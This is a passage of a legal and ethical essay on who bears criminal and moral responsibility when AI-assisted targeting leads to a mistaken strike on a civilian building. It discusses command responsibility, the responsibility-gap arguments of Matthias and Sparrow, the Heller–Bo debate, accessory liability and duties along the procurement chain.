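Knowing that some strikes will be mistaken cannot be enough to make someone responsible for them. A headquarters that carries out 100 strikes, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target, has about one chance in 38,000 of making no mistake. But its staff have good grounds to believe that each target is lawful, whereas the commander who strikes all 67 buildings has grounds to believe that each one probably is not. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that she did not care which buildings were civilian, and that the strikes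 together were an indiscriminate attack.

### When a superior should have known

Under the customary rule that West quotes, a military commander is also criminally responsible for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or had reason to know that they were committing or about to commit them, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them. She must also punish those responsible afterwards. The Rome Statute uses the phrase "should have known", so a commander can be convicted for a kind of negligence that would not make the attacker herself guilty.

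West distinguishes this legal doctrine from the broader military idea that a commander answers for everything her unit does. A navy can remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, even if he committed no crime. Criminal responsibility for subordinates is narrower. The commander must have had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did, and one of them must have committed a crime.

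The second condition is hard to meet when knowledge is divided. If the analyst, the legal adviser and the aircrew all made honest mistakes, those mistakes do not together amount to a crime, so the commander had none to prevent. The position would be different if a reviewer had knowingly approved civilian targets and this had been obvious from the computer logs.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to make sure that a system was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and intervene when it went wrong. Humans would bear the punishment, since disciplining a program would be pointless. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort, because their choices affect which targets the system recommends.

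These are sensible duties, but the legal analogy is weak. Scharf and Bazzy accept that a program has no intent, so it cannot commit the crime that command responsibility requires. If courts dropped that requirement, they would in effect create a new crime of negligently causing an attack on civilians. There may be a case for such a crime, but states would do better to legislate for it openly. The developer also lacks effective control in the usual sense, because an engineer who chose the training pictures two years before a strike cannot call it off.

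### What each person knew and should have asked

The table applies these distinctions to the warehouse. The operator is the officer who ran the program and passed its flags to the analyst.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have learned | What they should have asked or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The score of 0.92 and the 66 other flags | That roughly three flags in four were probably wrong | Whether anyone had tested the program in this region |
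| Analyst | That the video was four days old, and that the program had used it too | That a van on the second night was carrying chairs | What else the crates might hold; she should also have had the video's age added to the summary |
| Commander | The contents of her slide and the time of the assault | The date of the video, and that a drone was free | When anyone had last observed the building, and how often the program was wrong |
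| Procurement official | The warning about furniture depots | That the region had many of them | How staff would use the program, and whether they had received the warning |
| Developer | Which kinds of building its tests had mostly left out | How often the program was wrong in this war | Whether the buyer had understood the warning, and what errors users had found |

These duties have different sources. Article 57 clearly binds the commander, and it may bind the analyst if she had a say in planning the attack. The official's duties would come mainly from service regulations, and if those did not require him to forward the report, he may have broken no law. The developer's duties would come mainly from its contract or national law.

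None of the five meant to attack civilians, so a prosecutor would probably find no war crime. The finding could be different if the analyst had seen the chairs, realised that the warehouse was a furniture depot, and described it as a weapons store to get the strike approved. The Rome Statute allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. The court could therefore convict the analyst but not the commander she deceived.

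A person can be morally at fault for a mistaken strike even if no crime is found. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), a study of blame in human-machine teams, sets out three conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have known the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative, and been free to choose it.

The commander did not know how old the video was, but she could have found out by asking one question. She could also have waited a night for the drone. Her ignorance is a poor excuse because it was partly her own fault. The analyst knew the video's date and could have reported it in one line. If the operator's superiors had given him only seven minutes for each flag, he is less to blame, and much of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

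Dividing a fixed amount of blame among the five would be a mistake. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote the ethicist Ross Bellaby's remark that everyone involved can, in theory, bear full responsibility for the harm. If either the analyst or the commander had done what the table says, staff would probably have looked at the building again, so one person's failure to act does not make the other's less serious.

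### The argument for a responsibility gap

The people in the table could all have done something differently, but some philosophers worry about cases in which a machine kills by mistake and nobody could have done so. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote his conclusion that it would be unjust to blame people for machines they could not sufficiently control, which leaves what he called a responsibility gap.

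In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone in what would otherwise be a war crime. A programmer who warned the buyer about the weapon's limits has done what we can ask of a programmer. The commander ordered its use, but the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

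One reply to Sparrow is that the commander controls whether to use the weapon, even if she doesn't control what it does afterwards. Similarly, a factory owner who keeps a boiler she knows may explode cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't choose when it would happen. This reply works when someone knew or should have known about the risk, but not when a weapon passes thorough tests and then fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

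West accepts that nobody is criminally liable when a weapon fails because of a broken part or an unforeseeable software error, but considers these cases rare. Many people also help build ordinary weapons. In West's view, a commander's liability depends on whether she reasonably understood how the weapon worked, used it lawfully and as intended, and met her duties afterwards if it went wrong. If she did not, and a war crime followed, she would be liable.

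Much depends on the condition that a war crime followed. If a commander badly misunderstood her weapon but meant to attack only soldiers, there may be no war crime, even though she was careless. The criminal law therefore leaves a larger gap than West suggests. This gap exists because the crime of attacking civilians does not cover carelessness, not because the machine acts independently.

Sparrow's premise is also open to question. If a bridge collapses despite good engineering and careful inspection, we can mourn the dead without insisting that someone was to blame. War is different because people choose to use the weapon and usually expect it to kill. They therefore have a stronger duty to find out how it can fail, but they may not be able to discover every fault.

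The argument fits the warehouse strike less well, because people approved that strike. The greater danger there may be that investigators blame the person closest to the strike for everything. Bo cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on aviation accidents, where responsibility stayed focused on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Investigators could just as easily blame the officer who clicked "approve" on the warehouse, and they might never notice the official who filed the test report.

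### Heller and Bo on whether autonomous weapons make matters worse

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Heller (2023) challenges objections to these weapons that rest on their not being human. As Bo describes it, he argues in part that the responsibility gap predates autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime if it turns out to be civilian, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create an accountability problem only if they widen the existing gap. He expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would weaken the objection.

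Whether autonomous weapons widen the responsibility gap depends on how we measure it. Suppose that soldiers hit civilians in 50 of every 1,000 strikes, and that in five of those 50 someone did it deliberately and a court could convict them. Nobody is guilty in the other 45. Suppose also that autonomous weapons hit civilians in only 20 of every 1,000 strikes, but that no court could convict anyone for any of them. The number of strikes that hit civilians without anyone being guilty falls from 45 to 20, but their share of all strikes that hit civilians rises from 90 to 100 per cent. Heller's argument works for someone who cares most about how many civilians die. Someone who thinks that courts should be able to punish at least the worst cases may still object.

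Bo's main reply is that comparing soldiers with machines is artificial, because armed forces mostly use the two together. People affect the machine by selecting and labelling its data, and the machine affects their choices in turn. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier flaws in the system made inevitable. The program drew the analyst's attention to the warehouse, one of 1,000 buildings. If she had watched the same video without knowing that the program had flagged it, she might have taken the crates for furniture.

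Her headquarters could investigate this by showing the video to other analysts, with the flag visible to only half of them. The experiment would show how much the flag usually influences people, but not whether it changed this analyst's mind. Human and machine error are therefore often impossible to separate in a single strike, as Bo argues, but it may be possible to measure how much each contributes over many cases.

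Heller could also compare a headquarters that uses AI with one that does not, rather than soldiers with machines, and ask which hits fewer civilians. This would avoid much of Bo's criticism, but he would still need evidence. Bo points out that reliable figures for human errors in targeting are lacking, and that a weapon's accuracy in tests may be a poor guide to its performance in a new conflict. Without figures for both human errors and the weapons' performance in conflict, the claim that autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes is a prediction.

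Bo also objects that Heller treats the existing gap as a fair standard of comparison. In her view, prosecutions are rare because the law focuses on intended harm, governments lack the will to investigate, and many people regard mistakes in war as inevitable. Calling every wrong strike a mistake can also hide faults in the system that produced it. Her argument is persuasive in the warehouse case, where the missing date and the unforwarded report were both avoidable. A new system that lets careless people escape blame is not acceptable merely because the old one let at least as many escape.

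When Bo was writing, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or a similar AI system. She expects future cases to focus more on failures to supervise a system than on actively launching an attack, and more on foreseeable risks than on direct intent. This change could make the worst carelessness criminal. It could also put more pressure on operators, who are supposed to supervise machines but may have no way to check them, so courts would need to ask whether an operator had the time and information to intervene.

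### Accessories to a program's mistake

Scharf and Bazzy also want to hold people further from the strike responsible. Their article opens with a case much like the warehouse, in which software flags a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. Other scholars have tried to base something close to it on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Under that doctrine, members of a group could be guilty of crimes that foreseeably resulted from their shared plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine required some fault. They add that a special court in Cambodia refused to apply its broadest form and that the Rome Statute does not include it.

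Scharf and Bazzy prefer to treat the program as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory rather than a direct perpetrator because he had made a significant contribution, including weapons, to a group that he knew intended to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy think someone who knowingly contributes to a dangerous AI system could be responsible in a similar way. They hope this would stop developers from protecting themselves by avoiding tests that might reveal a fault.

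But the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. The staff who used the warehouse program thought they were attacking an arsenal, and the program itself could not intend anything. A developer who knows that its product makes mistakes is in a different position from someone who knowingly arms people planning a massacre. The *Katanga* case would be a closer match if a headquarters had decided to attack civilian homes and the developer had knowingly adapted its software to help.

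Scharf and Bazzy also think courts could adopt their proposals without a new treaty, but this may be more than judges can fairly do. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The rules on accessories are not strictly part of that definition, but a procurement official could still object that nobody had warned him that filing a report might make him a war criminal.

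### Duties all along the chain

Walker-Munro and Assaad offer another way to hold the official and the developer responsible, borrowed from Australian road-transport law. Under that law, everyone involved in transporting a heavy load must keep the transport safe so far as is reasonably practicable. If a lorry crashes because its driver was exhausted, investigators can look beyond the driver to the company that set an impossible timetable. A breach can lead to civil or criminal penalties, even without proof that anyone intended harm.

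They apply the idea to each stage in the life of a military system. Designers should obtain legal and ethical advice. Testers should cover every environment in which the armed forces plan to use the system, and must turn any safety problem they cannot fix into a mandatory warning. Sellers must disclose all possible safety problems before signing the contract. Once the system is in service, the armed forces should run their own tests and let only competent people operate it.

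Penalizing people for neglecting safety suits cases of divided knowledge much better than searching for one guilty mind. The procurement official could be at fault for keeping the warning to himself, even if he never imagined that anyone would die. Such a penalty would describe his failure more accurately than a conviction for attacking civilians. A developer could still argue that no practicable test would have revealed a fault. Secrecy might also prevent a court from examining the program, as Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge. Their rule that a person must be able to intervene at any time would prohibit weapons that continue to search after losing their connection.

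Organisations need such duties partly because people check less carefully when they assume that someone else is checking. Suppose four people review a target independently, and each would catch a mistake 60 per cent of the time. All four would miss it in about 2.6 per cent of cases (0.4⁴). If each relies on the other three and catches only 20 per cent of mistakes, all four would miss it in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴), though the file would show the same four approvals.

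Good records could show the difference. A headquarters should keep the slide, the summary, the score and the version of the program exactly as they were when the commander approved the strike, and record which files each reviewer opened. It has to save these at the time because engineers may later change the program so much that nobody can reproduce its result. If staff fear that every note will be used against them, they may write less or invent reassuring reasons. An automatic record of what was on the screen is harder to embellish than a written explanation.

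Each data source should also have a named owner, who receives corrections and records when someone last checked the data. The 2019 remarks about the Minab site, for instance, needed to reach someone whose job was to act on them. The owner must have the staff and authority to correct the database, so that they are not blamed for errors they had no means to fix.

The third duty is to pass on known limits in words that the next person can use. The developer should write "we tested very few furniture depots, so the program may mistake them for weapons stores", because an overall accuracy figure would hide the problem. The official should forward the warning, and the headquarters should confirm that it has reached the analysts. The United States developed a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by the time West wrote. It includes a related commitment that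 defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data sources behind their systems.

A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, suggests how a unit might put such duties into practice. Before a strike, the operator would state the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. Staff would flag targets that came from a recently updated model or from uncertain data. A second officer would have to approve recommendations above a set level of risk. These steps would leave a useful record, but a commander could repeat "confidence 0.92" without knowing what it meant. The article also proposes a more demanding check, in which the legal adviser asks whether staff can show, without relying on the AI, that the target is lawful.

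### Relying on a system that others have certified

A commander cannot test every program herself, so she must be able to rely on other people's checks. If competent officials certified the warehouse program for finding possible weapons stores, and she had no reason to doubt their work, she could reasonably use it to decide which buildings her analysts should examine.

Like a legal review, a certificate covers one version of a program under stated conditions, and it gives a commander much less protection outside those conditions. Even within them, she cannot ignore signs that the program is making mistakes. If 10 of the last 12 buildings that the program flagged and her troops searched contained only furniture, those searches are better evidence of how the program performs in that town than the certificate is.

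Certification also does not remove the need for other feasible checks. West argues that a commander may not use an AI system that is worse at distinguishing lawful targets than the people available to her. In the warehouse case, the commander could have used a drone flight as well as the program, and the program's certification does not explain why she chose not to.

The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's model recommends with a confidence score of 0.94. He did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. If troops are under fire and no further check is possible in that time, he may have to rely on the ally's testing and intelligence. He remains bound by Australian law and his own rules of engagement, so he cannot simply adopt the ally's legal standard. His superiors should have learned how the ally tests its model before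 they put him in that position.

A state can less easily blame the certifiers than a commander can. If the certifiers were state officials, their carelessness counts as the state's conduct, and if the state hired a private company, it must still answer for its decision to accept the company's work.
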